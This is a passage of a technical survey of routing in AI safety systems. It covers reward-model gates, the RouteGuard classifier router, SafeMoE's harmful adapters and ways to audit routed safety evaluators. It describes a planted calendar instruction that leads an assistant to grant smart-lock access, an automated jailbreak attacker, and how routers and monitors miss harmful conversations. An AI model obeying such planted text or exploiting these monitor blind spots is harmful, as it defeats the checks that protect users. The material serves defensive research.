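|---|---|---|---|---|
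| Random choice | 84.5 | 58.4 | 73.5 | 56.1 |
| LASeR | 85.5 | 60.5 | 74.0 | 56.4 |
| Majority vote of all four | 85.6 | 60.8 | 74.2 | 56.7 |
| Best single reward model on each test | 87.7 | 61.9 | 74.5 | 57.0 |
| BayesianRouter | 88.2 | 63.2 | 75.7 | 57.4 |

BayesianRouter scored highest in every column, but it beat the best single model in the simulation by only about 17 pairs. An oracle router would score 100 percent, because Wu and Lu kept only pairs that at least one reward model judged correctly. The router's initial training helped much more on familiar data, where it reached 90.3 percent against 81.4 for the best single model. On the simulation's safety pairs, this initial router was right 96.2 percent of the time, less often than one of the four reward models alone, which was right on 97.6 percent.

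Wu and Lu also measured how much the missing feedback lowers accuracy. They rewarded the version without initial training for choosing a model whose loss on a pair was no higher than the average of all four. The share of correct preferences rose from 85.7 to 87.7 percent, but this method requires running every reward model, which routing is meant to avoid. They don't report how often BayesianRouter chose each model, so it's unclear whether it used all four or relied mainly on the best one.

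Sprejer and colleagues (2025) keep all the judges and learn how to combine them, aiming to match the preferences of different kinds of people. Each judge is a language model with its own scoring rubric. Their method is closer to ArmoRM's gate than to a bandit.

### When safety decides 2 percent of the pairs

With a soft gate, the model computes every score for every response, so a score with little weight isn't cut off from training the way an unselected expert is. In a model like ArmoRM, where everything but the gate is frozen, the safety score stays as accurate as it was, but the gate can still learn to give it almost no weight.

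Suppose the only two qualities are helpfulness and safety, and in 20 of 1,000 preference pairs people preferred the safer response even though it was less helpful. A gate that gives safety no weight can still get the other 980 pairs right. Ignoring safety lowers overall accuracy by at most 2 points, even though the gate gets all 20 of those pairs wrong.

Training can push a gate in this direction. For each pair, let $\Delta_i$ be the preferred response's score for quality i minus the rejected response's, let $\Delta_R$ be the weighted average of these differences, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct preference. Gradient descent changes the gate's raw score for quality i in proportion to

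$$\beta\,(1 - p)\; g_i\, (\Delta_i - \Delta_R)$$

where $\beta$ is the scaling factor applied to the final scores. If both responses are equally safe and the preferred one is more helpful, $\Delta_{\text{safety}}$ is zero and $\Delta_R$ is positive, so safety loses weight. Say that the preferred response is 0.2 more helpful in each of the 980 ordinary pairs, and 0.8 safer but 0.4 less helpful in the other 20. With a safety weight of 0.1 and $\beta$ = 5, the ordinary pairs push the weight down about three times as hard as the safety pairs push it up. As the weight shrinks, so does every later correction to it, because $g_i$ multiplies them all.

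With $\beta$ = 100, the direction reverses. The model is almost certain about the ordinary pairs, so they contribute little gradient and most of it comes from the 20 safety pairs. ArmoRM's scaling factor starts at 100 and is trainable, which makes this form of collapse less likely in ArmoRM.

Needless refusals are a harder problem. Suppose that in 50 of the 980 ordinary pairs, the rejected response refused a harmless request and had the higher safety score. If the gate can't distinguish these prompts from the 20 where the safety score should determine the ranking, a safety weight large enough to rank those 20 pairs correctly may reverse the ranking of the 50. Accuracy would then be 95 percent, compared with 98 percent for ignoring safety.

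The gate computes its weights from the prompt alone. This helps it distinguish a request for bomb instructions from a question about how to kill the lights, but the weights can't reflect a danger that only the response introduces. For example, if one of two answers to an ordinary question about headaches recommends a dangerous dose, the weights are the same as they would be if both answers were safe.

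A low average weight on safety doesn't prove that the gate has collapsed, since most prompts may not need a high one. But the weight has to be high on prompts where safety determines which response is better. If it isn't, responses that sacrifice safety for helpfulness will get the highest scores, and a policy trained against the reward model will learn to write more of them. This can make the problem much larger than 2 percent.

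Some ways of combining scores don't depend on how often each quality decides the outcome. *ENCORE* (2025) gives less weight to safety rules whose ratings have high entropy. A rule that responses rarely break has low entropy, so it should keep a high weight, but so would a useless rule that gave every response the same rating. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists another method for ensembles, worst-case optimisation, which uses the lowest score that any reward model gives. Applied to separate qualities, this would stop a response's helpfulness from making up for its danger, but a low score for something trivial could also give a good response a low overall score. Vetoes like those in Meta's system avoid this problem by applying only to the standards that developers consider essential.

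## Sending conversations to specialised safety classifiers in RouteGuard

RouteGuard, which Mo and colleagues published in May 2026, uses a router to send conversations to five specialised safety classifiers. Even if every classifier works well, the router can send a harmful conversation to the wrong one or to none.

### GuardZoo and its five domains

Mo and colleagues first built GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations from nine existing safety datasets. Human annotators labelled every conversation using a single list of 15 categories, and judged 16,037 safe and 16,423 unsafe. About 35 percent of the unsafe conversations belong to two or more categories.

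In one of these, a user asks an assistant for the details of a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction to give someone permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the assistant obeys. The annotators labelled this as an agent-safety violation, a cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour, so the correct route includes three classifiers.

The table shows how the 15 categories are divided and how many unsafe conversations belong to just one category.

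| Classifier | Categories | Single-category conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Social risks | Hate speech, controversial politics, misinformation, sexual content | 3,885 |
| Physical harm | Violence, weapons and drugs; self-harm; mental health crises; animal abuse; child abuse | 2,613 |
| Non-violent misconduct | Non-violent unethical behaviour | 1,929 |
| Cybersecurity | Cyberattacks, copyright, sensitive information | 1,437 |
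| Agent safety | Agent safety | 629 |

Only 14 categories appear here. The paper's appendix doesn't assign the fifteenth, terrorism and organised crime, to any classifier, although 154 conversations fall only in that category. This may be an omission from the list. If it isn't, even a perfect router would have no suitable classifier for those conversations.

Each classifier is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3Guard, an existing safety model. It learns to label violations in its own domain and to return an empty set for everything else, including violations in other domains. The router is another fine-tuned Qwen3Guard model. The system takes the union of the labels from the classifiers that ran. If they all return an empty set, it treats the conversation as safe.

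Because of this training, if the router sends a conversation about self-harm only to the cybersecurity classifier, that classifier should return nothing, and the system treats the conversation as safe. Sending a conversation to an unnecessary extra classifier does much less harm, because the extra classifier should also return nothing.

### What separate training prevents

In RouteGuard, human labels alone determine which examples train each classifier, so the feedback loop that deprives some experts of training examples in a mixture-of-experts layer can't arise. The router is also trained on labels that cover all five domains, which correct it when it leaves out a domain it should have chosen. However, these labels only indicate which domains a conversation belongs to, not whether each domain's classifier would judge it correctly.

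The router can still favour common answers. The null route is correct for 49 percent of GuardZoo, while agent safety accounts for only 6 percent of the single-category violations. A router that never selected agent safety would lose little accuracy. A new kind of harm that resembles none of the five domains would probably get the null route.

A feedback loop could also return after deployment if an operator retrained the router on the system's own verdicts. Suppose the router sends 50 of 1,000 harmful conversations to the null route. No classifier runs on those 50, so the system records them as safe, and retraining teaches the router to send similar conversations to the null route too. To avoid this, the operator would need labels from outside the system.

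### A small gain over one general model

Mo and colleagues compared RouteGuard with general models that they fine-tuned on all the categories at once. RouteGuard had a category F1 of 70.99, against 70.54 for the best general model. This 0.45-point gap is a weak reason to build six models instead of one. General models were also a strong baseline for deciding only whether a conversation was safe.

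Category F1 covers only the unsafe conversations, so false alarms on safe ones don't affect it. GuardZoo also has roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe conversations, whereas real traffic is nearly all safe. A small advantage in category F1 is therefore weak evidence about how often RouteGuard would wrongly flag ordinary users.

The results favour RouteGuard more on unfamiliar data. Every system did worse on conversations from sources kept out of training, but RouteGuard did best overall, with the clearest gains in naming the category. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that this test doesn't cover new languages or rapidly emerging threats.

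The next table compares the classifiers by domain, using macro F1, which gives each category in the domain equal weight. The specialists and the smaller general model each have 0.6 billion parameters, and the larger general model has 8 billion.

| Domain | Specialist | Small general model | Large general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.7 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
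| Physical harm | 78.6 | 73.1 | 78.3 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| Social risks | 70.7 | 68.9 | 74.2 |

Agent safety benefits by far the most from a specialist, perhaps because records of tool use look very different from ordinary chat. On social risks, the large general model outperforms even the bigger specialist, which has 8 billion parameters and scored only 71.8.

These figures help explain why the overall gain is small. Agent safety is only one category, while social risks cover four. If each domain is weighted by its number of categories, the small specialists average 78.8 and the large general model 78.5. A developer might do better using a specialist for agent safety and one large general model for the rest.

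Specialists also make it easier to add a new domain. Mo and colleagues introduced the five domains one at a time. General models fine-tuned on each new domain in turn got worse at naming categories. For RouteGuard, they trained one new classifier at each step, left the old ones unchanged and updated the router. This preserved performance better. But the router's update used a 20 percent sample of data from all the domains, while the general models were fine-tuned only on the new one. Giving the general models the same sample would make the comparison fairer.

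### When the classifiers are nearly identical

Simpler routers did much worse than RouteGuard's with the same five specialists. One copied the domains of the most similar training conversations, and another was a small network that used fixed text embeddings (vectors that summarise a text). Their inputs may have lacked the necessary detail, as in SafeRoute's test with a separate text encoder. RouteGuard's router also starts out as a safety model, which may contribute to its advantage as much as its larger size or its way of writing out domains.

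Mo and colleagues also tested whether the specialists were necessary by replacing them with five general classifiers, each fine-tuned on all the categories with a different random seed. To train a router to pick two of these, they tried all ten possible pairs on each conversation and used the pair with the best combined answer as the label, which gave the router full counterfactual feedback.

Pairs of general classifiers scored slightly higher than the specialists on macro F1 when the router had 0.6 billion parameters. With a 4-billion-parameter router, RouteGuard scored highest, at 70.24, and the general classifiers improved little.

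This is likely because the best pair of near-copies for a conversation depends mostly on chance differences in training. If one copy misclassifies a sarcastic insult that another classifies correctly, little in the text would let a router predict this. With specialists, the text usually shows which ones suit the conversation, so a more capable router makes better choices. The specialists are useful only if the router can tell their domains apart.

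### Recall as a product

A harmful conversation with one violation has to pass two steps before RouteGuard flags it correctly. The router must choose the right domain, and that domain's classifier must then detect the violation. The system's recall is therefore

$$\text{recall} = P(\text{correct route}) \times P(\text{detection} \mid \text{correct route})$$

If the router sends 95 percent of harmful conversations to the right classifier, and the classifier detects 90 percent of the violations it receives, recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 percent. Out of 1,000 harmful conversations, 50 never reach the right classifier, and the classifier misses 95 of the other 950. Even a perfect classifier would leave the 50 undetected. A general model with a recall of 86 percent would detect slightly more harmful conversations than this system, even though its recall is below the specialised classifier's 90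 percent.

The classifier's detection rate has to be measured on conversations that the router sent to the right place. If its 90 percent comes from a test on all the harmful conversations, the system's recall could be between 85 and 90 percent. Recall is 90 percent if the classifier would have missed all the misrouted conversations anyway, and 85 percent if it would have caught them all. The actual figure is probably in between, since a well-disguised request can get past both the router and the classifier.

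This calculation can't be done for RouteGuard itself, because the appendix defines the null route and the F1 measures but gives neither recall by domain nor the number of harmful conversations sent to the null route. An overall figure wouldn't be enough, because it could be high even if the router never chose the agent-safety classifier.

A conversation with several violations has more than one chance of being detected. Suppose a conversation has violations in two domains, and each domain's classifier detects its own violation with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the other. If the router leaves out each domain independently 5 percent of the time, at least one classifier flags the conversation 97.9 percent of the time. If the router instead gives 5 percent of such conversations the null route and is otherwise correct, at least one classifier flags the conversation only 94 percent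 of the time. The share that goes undetected nearly triples because a null route removes both chances of detection.

Systems that sort documents into a tree of topics have the same problem. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Progressive Filtering* (2016), each classifier passes down the tree only the documents it accepts. Researchers call it the "blocking problem" when the process stops at a point where an ideal system would continue. A wrong null route blocks a conversation in the same way, at the top of the tree.

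*HCRE* (2026) measures how much damage an early mistake can do. Its language model works out how two entities, such as people or places, are related by choosing a path through four levels of categories. Without a verification step, the first choice was correct in 34.6 percent of cases and the last in 28.1 percent. About four-fifths of the paths that started correctly therefore also ended correctly, and nearly all the errors came from the first choice. Verifying the predictions raised the two figures to 72.7 and 55.2 percent. RouteGuard's router is presumably much more accurate than HCRE's unverified first choice, but the example shows how an unreliable first step can limit overall accuracy even when the later classifiers are good.

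### False alarms without a null route

Running all five classifiers on every conversation would eliminate missed routes, and it might take no more compute than routing. The classifiers have 0.6 billion parameters each, or 3 billion in total, while the router alone has 4 billion. The router is therefore worth using only if it leads to better verdicts, mainly by preventing false alarms.

Because RouteGuard takes the union of the verdicts, one mistaken classifier is enough to flag a safe conversation. If each of the five classifiers wrongly flags 2 percent of safe conversations, and their mistakes are independent, running them all flags 9.6 percent. If a router instead gives 95 percent of safe conversations the null route and sends each of the rest to one classifier, the false alarm rate falls to 0.1 percent. The real reduction would be smaller, because the safe conversations that the router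 sends to a classifier probably resemble unsafe ones, which makes the classifier more likely to flag them.

*Send Probabilities, Not Answers* (2026) measured how false alarms build up in a team of AI agents, each watching one camera. A single agent reported 7 percent of absent object types as present. When the team counted an object as present if any agent reported it, the team was right about absent objects 79.9 percent of the time with four cameras and 46.6 percent with 32. If the agents' mistakes had been independent, those figures would have been about 75 and 10 percent, so the agents must often have made the same mistakes. The paper's method, which has agents send probabilities instead of answers, reached 98.9 percent.

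Requiring agreement is another way to reduce false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026) studied systems that search databases to detect invented citations. Flagging a citation when any of three databases lacked it gave a false alarm rate of 73 percent. Flagging it only when all three lacked it reduced the rate to 5 percent, but the system missed more citations with corrupted details. Requiring agreement wouldn't work for RouteGuard, because most violations belong to one domain and the other four classifiers should return nothing. Requiring even two classifiers to agree would discard most correct detections. Using the classifiers' probabilities is more promising, since one very confident classifier could still be enough to flag a conversation.

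A single model that assigns all the labels avoids the routing problem. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one that can assign any combination of 14 harm types to a text. But if the model classifies a response as a refusal, it automatically marks the response as safe. A response that starts with an apology and then gives the harmful instructions anyway could therefore pass if the model misclassifies it as a refusal.

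### Why equal load is the wrong target

Suppose that each harmful conversation contains one violation, and that five domains account for 50, 25, 15, 8 and 2 percent of these conversations. If a balancing method sends 20 percent to each domain's classifier, the first domain exceeds its classifier's share by 30 percentage points and the second by 5. At least 35 percent of harmful conversations must therefore go to the wrong classifier, however good the router is.

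RouteGuard's classifiers return nothing for violations outside their own domains, so the system would miss violations in conversations sent to the wrong classifier. If each classifier detected 90 percent of the violations in its domain, recall would fall from 90 percent with perfect routing to at most 58.5 percent. The single-category conversations in GuardZoo are more evenly distributed, but equal loads would still send at least 22 percent of them to the wrong classifier.

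The hardware argument for equal loads doesn't apply here either. An operator can even out the work across machines by running several copies of the busiest classifier and one copy of the least used, without changing which classifier receives each conversation.

Balancing load across the safety classifiers over short periods would cause the same kind of harm that Qiu and colleagues found from balancing it within micro-batches. During a wave of attempted cyberattacks, for example, the cybersecurity classifier should receive most of the traffic.

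*Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) uses a more suitable measure, the mutual information between an input's domain and the expert that the router selects. It is zero when inputs from every domain are split among the experts in the same proportions, and highest when the domain can always be determined from the selected expert. In the example with five domains, a router that picks classifiers at random has the highest possible load entropy, ln 5 = 1.61, but zero mutual information. A perfect router's load entropy and mutual information are both 1.26.

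High mutual information can show that a router distinguishes between domains, but checking whether it chooses the correct classifier requires labels. A router that always swapped cybersecurity and social risks would also score 1.26.

The case for balancing is stronger when the options are still learning from the inputs they receive. In *FLEX-MoE* (2025), 20 devices jointly train eight image experts, and each device has pictures from only a few classes. In one test, giving each device the experts that best suited its data gave 51.3 percent accuracy. Keeping the loads nearly equal as well raised accuracy to 61.0 percent. Random assignment also gave nearly equal loads, but accuracy was only 7.2 percent, so balance helped only when the experts also suited the data. If a new safety classifier needs more examples, its developers can add them to its training data without misrouting live conversations.

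### Balanced but unsafe experts in SafeMoE

Routing can also be dangerous even when loads are balanced. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe SafeMoE, a system in which the router affects how a language model answers. They fine-tuned 18 adapters (small sets of extra weights), each on harmful responses in one category, such as cybercrime. They then froze the adapters and trained a router in each layer to choose two of them for every token. The routers learned from only 800 examples, all safe and informative responses to harmful requests.

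SafeMoE is based on the idea that harmful responses contain knowledge that is also useful in safe ones. With Mistral-7B as the base model, GPT-4o judged 90.8 percent of SafeMoE's responses safe, compared with 17.4 percent of the base model's, and SafeMoE's responses were also more informative. Without the router, the individual adapters gave safe responses only 2.8 percent of the time, so the system's safety depends almost entirely on how the router combines them.

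Hashemzadeh and colleagues measured the load on each of the 18 adapters in a version that chooses one adapter per token and keeps it through all the layers. An equal share would be 5.6 percent. The least-used adapter received 2.31 percent and the busiest about 9 percent, so none was close to being abandoned. The choice of adapters also varied with the category of the request. GPT-4o judged 84 percent of this version's responses safe.

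Another version chose one adapter based on the last token of the request and used it for the whole response, and its responses became unsafe. The reported collapse is a collapse in safety, which can happen even if requests are spread evenly over the adapters. Since every adapter is harmful by itself, letting any one of them write the entire response would be unsafe however the load was distributed.

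An attacker could exploit this dependence on the router. An automated attacker that repeatedly rewrote its requests succeeded on 1 percent of one set of harmful requests but 25 percent of another. Anyone with access to the weights could bypass the router, so Hashemzadeh and colleagues did not release the harmful adapters. When RouteGuard's router makes a mistake, a harmful conversation goes unflagged, but the language model may still have refused the request. SafeMoE has no second safeguard, because it relies on the router itself to keep responses safe.

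## Testing whether a router of safety evaluators has collapsed

Suppose a system handles a million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its router can send a conversation to any of four evaluators, which look for fraud, self-harm, cyberattacks and weapons, or give it the null route. Four tests can show whether the router and the evaluators still work, and each can find a fault that the earlier ones miss. Researchers have tried some of these tests on safety evaluators and others only on language models.

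### Loads and recall by category

The easiest test compares each evaluator's load with the load its category should produce. It needs no new labels, and engineers already use load checks on mixture-of-experts models. Suppose each harmful conversation belongs to one category, and the router also sends about 1 percent of harmless conversations to an evaluator as a precaution.

| Evaluator | Harmful conversations per day | Harmless ones it also receives | Expected load | Random conversations needed to find 300 harmful ones |
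|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 500 | 2,500 | 3,000 | 600,000 |
| Self-harm | 300 | 2,500 | 2,800 | 1 million |
| Cyberattacks | 150 | 2,500 | 2,650 | 2 million |
| Weapons | 50 | 2,500 | 2,550 | 6 million |

If the router stops choosing the weapons evaluator, the evaluator's load drops to zero and the operator can notice within minutes. But suppose the router sends real weapons requests to the null route and keeps sending the evaluator harmless questions about hunting. The evaluator's load then falls from 2,550 to 2,500, about as much as it varies by chance from day to day.

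The operator can detect this fault by measuring recall on labelled cases. The operator runs known weapons requests through the router and counts how many reach the weapons evaluator. If the router misses 1 percent of such requests, the chance of no misses in n cases is $0.99^n$, which falls below 5 percent at n = 299. About 300 cases without a miss therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is below 1 percent.

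Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3/n when no events occur. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, with n as the size of the subgroup. The invented system therefore needs 300 cases per category, or 1,200 in total. With 75 per category, finding no misses would only show that each miss rate is below about 4 percent. One miss in a category raises the number of cases it needs from 300 to about 470, and two raise it to about 630.

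These calculations treat the cases as independent. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves that exact bounds of this kind still hold when a system routes a language model judge's verdicts by uncertainty, if the thresholds are fixed. An operator who tunes the thresholds on the labelled cases needs new labelled cases for the test.

The same cases can also test the evaluators, since the system's recall is the rate of correct routing times the rate of correct detection. Evaluators usually miss far more than 1 percent of cases. If one misses 10 percent, 300 cases are enough to estimate its miss rate to within about 3.4 percentage points.

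Mo and colleagues came closest to this test on a real safety router, but they reported F1 by domain instead of the router's recall. Their labels are also not fully independent of language models, because three models labelled all 32,460 conversations in GuardZoo and people decided only the 12,327 on which the models disagreed. If all three models called a harmful conversation safe, the benchmark would count a wrong null route as correct.

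Labelled cases can also overstate how well a system handles unfamiliar traffic. The largest RouteGuard system scored an F1 of 72.2 across all category labels on familiar sources, but 53.0 on sources kept out of training.

### A random share of traffic for every evaluator

Labelled cases contain only the kinds of harm that someone has already collected. If a new investment scam appears and the router gives it the null route, recall on the old fraud cases stays the same. To find the scam, the operator can send a random share of live traffic to all four evaluators, whatever the router chose. Random choices let a language model router rediscover a good model in a similar way.

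At a base rate of 0.1 percent, an operator has to audit about 300,000 random conversations to find 300 harmful ones. If the operator audits 1 percent of traffic, or 10,000 conversations a day, the search takes 30 days. Finding 300 weapons cases takes 600 days, so for rare categories the operator has to rely mainly on labelled cases.

As in a cascade, many flags will be false at such a low base rate. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content violating its policies. They point out that if 0.1 percent of content violates a policy and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, about half of all flags are false. With $\theta_L$ for the measured share, $f$ for the false alarm rate and $r$ for the labeller's recall,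 the corrected share is

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_L - f}{r - f}$$

If the measured share is 0.19 percent, the false alarm rate 0.1 percent and recall 90 percent, the true share is about 0.1 percent. This calculation corrects the share but doesn't identify which flags are false, so people still have to check them.

People also have to check some conversations that no evaluator flagged. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested a cascade in which a small model solved school mathematics problems, a second model judged its solutions, and rejected problems went to a stronger model. They repeatedly retrained the small model on the corrections. The error rate of the delivered answers stayed near 3 percent when judged by the second model, but ranged from 14 to 32 percent when checked against the known answers. This was a single training run on mathematics,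 but a safety audit that relies on its own evaluators for labels could have the same problem.

### Labelling where the evaluators disagree

Running four evaluators on 300,000 conversations costs much less than paying people to label them all, and people can use the evaluators' verdicts to choose which conversations to label. Suppose the system flags a few hundred conversations, and in 3,000 of the others, an evaluator that the router didn't choose would have raised a flag. People label all 3,000 of these disputed conversations and a random 3,000 of the roughly 297,000 that remain, which takes 6,000 labels instead of 300,000. Each harmful conversation in the random sample counts as 99 in the estimate because the sample contains about one in 99 of the remaining conversations.

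If the system correctly flags 250 harmful conversations, and people find 30 more in the disputed group and none in the random group, the estimated recall is 250/280, or 89 percent. But finding none in 3,000 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.1 percent, or 297 more harmful conversations among the 297,000. Recall could then be as low as 43 percent. The method greatly reduces the labeling needed to find harm that at least one evaluator detects, but it barely helps with harm that all four miss. To show with 95 percent confidence that the large group contains no more than three harmful conversations, people would have to label just over half of it, or about 157,000 conversations, without finding any.

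Pinterest has used a similar method daily for over a year. Its system samples content in proportion to views multiplied by a risk score, then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. A small constant added to the score keeps even very low-scoring content eligible. For three policies, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone.

Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate worse. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46 percent, but sampling by its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling by the plain score, because a few violations with low scores then had very large weights. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines scores with fixed groups to protect against badly calibrated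 scores.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of sampling to audit safety judges. The researchers trained a Llama model with the decision model Jev as its safety reward, then chose 200 responses from groups defined by the verdicts of Jev and Qwen3Guard. Among responses that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard flagged, people judged 13.3 percent harmful. Among those that both judges rated safe, the figure was 0.1 percent after reweighting.

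### Removing one evaluator at a time

Suppose the cyberattack evaluator breaks and returns nothing for every conversation. The router sends most cyberattacks to the fraud evaluator as well, and that evaluator flags them. Loads stay normal, recall on cyberattacks stays high, and the random audit finds few misses. But the system now depends on one evaluator for two categories, and an update to the fraud evaluator could leave it unable to detect either fraud or cyberattacks.

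To find how often each evaluator is essential, the operator discards one evaluator's verdicts at a time and counts how many outcomes change, as researchers do when they mask experts in a language model. This test can use stored verdicts from the 1,200 labelled cases, so it needs no new labels. If discarding the cyberattack evaluator's verdicts changes no outcomes in the 300 cyberattack cases, the operator can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the evaluator is essential for less than 1 percent of such cases. A second version removes the evaluator from the router's options and reruns the cases, which shows whether the router can find a substitute.

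If two working evaluators duplicate each other, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the operator should also remove evaluators in pairs. With four evaluators, there are only six pairs to test. Removal tests come from work on language models. Mo and colleagues added classifiers to RouteGuard one at a time, but they didn't report what happened when they removed one.

### Harm that every evaluator misses

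These tests can detect harm that every evaluator misses only if they use independent labels. Such cases would be rare if evaluators made independent mistakes. For example, two evaluators that each miss 10 percent of harmful conversations would both miss only 1 percent of them.

Safety judges share far more misses than they would if their errors were independent. On a test set with 267 human-labelled harmful responses, Jev confidently rated 30 as safe. Lee and colleagues compared Jev with two open safety classifiers, each set to refer the same share of uncertain cases to another judge. Llama-Guard-3 confidently missed 15 of the same 30 responses, and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors were independent, Llama-Guard-3 would be expected to miss about three of them.

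More capable judges helped little. Of the 200 audited responses, human annotators labelled ten as harmful that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of the ten. The sample is small, and the two annotators had not both called any of the ten harmful before they settled on a final label. Some of these shared misses may therefore be borderline cases on which people also disagree.

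Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how much shared failures limit routing. If every model fails on a fraction $\beta$ of queries, no router, vote or cascade that returns one of their answers can be right on more than $1 - \beta$ of them, a limit Chen calls the co-failure ceiling.

| Task | Models | Queries that every model failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2 percent |
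| Programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9 percent |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0 |
| Graduate-level science, free answers | (not all 52) | 10 of 79 | 12.7 percent |

The last two rows use questions from the same benchmark. Multiple-choice options give every model a chance of guessing correctly, so the models in a large pool rarely all fail on the same question. The counts are small, so the margins of error are wide. The programming figure, for example, could be anywhere from 2.6 to 17.6 percent.

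Engineers often measure how strongly pairs of models' errors correlate, but these correlations don't determine the best result a router could achieve. Suppose three evaluators judge four harmful conversations. In one pool, all three catch the first conversation, and a different pair misses each of the others. In another pool, all three miss the first conversation, and a different single evaluator misses each of the others. In both pools, each evaluator misses two conversations and each pair shares one miss. Yet the right router could catch all four conversations with the first pool and only three with the second. On the mathematics problems, a standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail together on 2.3 percent of problems, less than half the actual share.

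Chen's models answered general questions, but the limit also applies to a system that flags a conversation when any of its safety evaluators does. If all four evaluators miss the same 30 of the 300 labelled fraud cases, better routing can't raise recall on that set above 90 percent. The limit may be low for specialised evaluators like RouteGuard's, because if the fraud evaluator misses a scam, the other three will usually miss it too.

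### Recalibrating after a replacement

A router can fail after someone replaces an evaluator, even if the new one is better. Suppose the old fraud evaluator gave most scams a score above 0.7, and the system flags anything above 0.5. If the new evaluator ranks conversations just as well but scores most scams at about 0.4, the system stops flagging them. The router still sends the new evaluator the same conversations, so the loads don't change.

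Ghosh and Chakraborty (2026) measured this effect in *Route, Communicate, and Reason*, using a system of six agents that answer questions together. Learned gates choose which agents to consult and which results to discard. The system scored 78.2 percent on MMLU-Pro. When the researchers replaced an agent's language model without recalibrating, accuracy fell to 60.1 percent in the first batch of questions and was still only 71.4 percent in the tenth.

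Their repair uses 64 reference queries to re-estimate one small function for the new model and changes nothing else. The function subtracts the mean of the model's outputs, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. In the fraud example, if the old evaluator's scores had a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the new one's have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a new score of 0.4 is two standard deviations above the mean. That corresponds to 0.7 on the old scale, so the system flags the scam again.

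| Original model | Replacement | Accuracy in the first batch | Batches until recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | The same model | 78.1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | 74.7 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Newer Qwen model | 75.4 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.3 | 9 |
| Any | Any, without recalibration | 60.1 | More than 20 |

Even with recalibration, accuracy was up to nine points lower at first, so an operator should test a new evaluator before it replaces the old one. A safety system also needs carefully chosen reference cases, because if 0.1 percent of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 64 has a 94 percent chance of containing no harmful ones. Reference sets of 64 cases may be enough to correct a scale, but 64 harmful cases without a miss would only show that the miss rate is below about 5 percent.

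Lee and colleagues repeated their checks on an actual safety judge when Jev moved from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0. Rescoring all 4,324 test items cost 14 cents. The two versions agreed on at least 98.2 percent of items in each dataset, and confident misses fell from 30 to 29. The old confidence threshold of 0.93 still met their accuracy requirement. Choosing the threshold again from 100 calibration items would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two items, so they kept 0.93.

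### The cheapest router that passed

Operators often test many versions of a router and deploy the cheapest one that meets their requirements. In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on stored results from RouterBench, covering 19 kinds of tasks. The requirements were a maximum error rate on answered queries and a minimum share of queries answered. They built the candidate routers on 20 percent of the data, picked the cheapest that met both requirements on another 20 percent, and tested it on the remaining 60 percent. The chosen router failed at least one requirement in 32.2 percent of deployments. With learned routers on a different benchmark, it failed in 334 of 983 deployments (34 percent).

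Cheap routers tend to use weaker models or answer fewer queries, so they are often close to a limit. Picking the cheapest router that passes therefore favours those that were lucky in the test. The 300-case test has this problem too. A router that misses 1 percent of weapons requests has a 4.9 percent chance of passing with no misses. If an operator tries 20 such routers on separate sets of cases, the chance that at least one passes is 63 percent. The problem is worse in a safety system because every null route saves money, so the cheapest router is likely to be one that skips the evaluators too often.

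When Hu and colleagues picked a router on one sample and checked it on a fresh one, it still failed in 21.1 percent of deployments, because the check only required the measured rates to meet the limits. Requiring a margin of 5 percentage points reduced failures to 7.3 percent, and a margin of 10 points reduced them to 1.8 percent. Their own method, which requires a 5-point margin after allowing for the uncertainty in each router's results, reduced failures to 0.7 percent, but the routers it deployed cost more than twice as much on average. With the 5-point margin alone, testing on 40 percent of the data instead of 10 percent also cut the share of all decisions that led to a failed deployment from 10.7 to 3.2 percent.

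These results come from stored benchmark answers, not from safety evaluators or live traffic. In the invented system, the operator could choose a router on one set of cases and then require it to miss none of 300 new cases in each category. Alternatively, the operator could test all 20 candidates on the same cases. This would take about 600 cases per category to keep the overall chance of passing a router that misses 1 percent or more to at most 5 percent.
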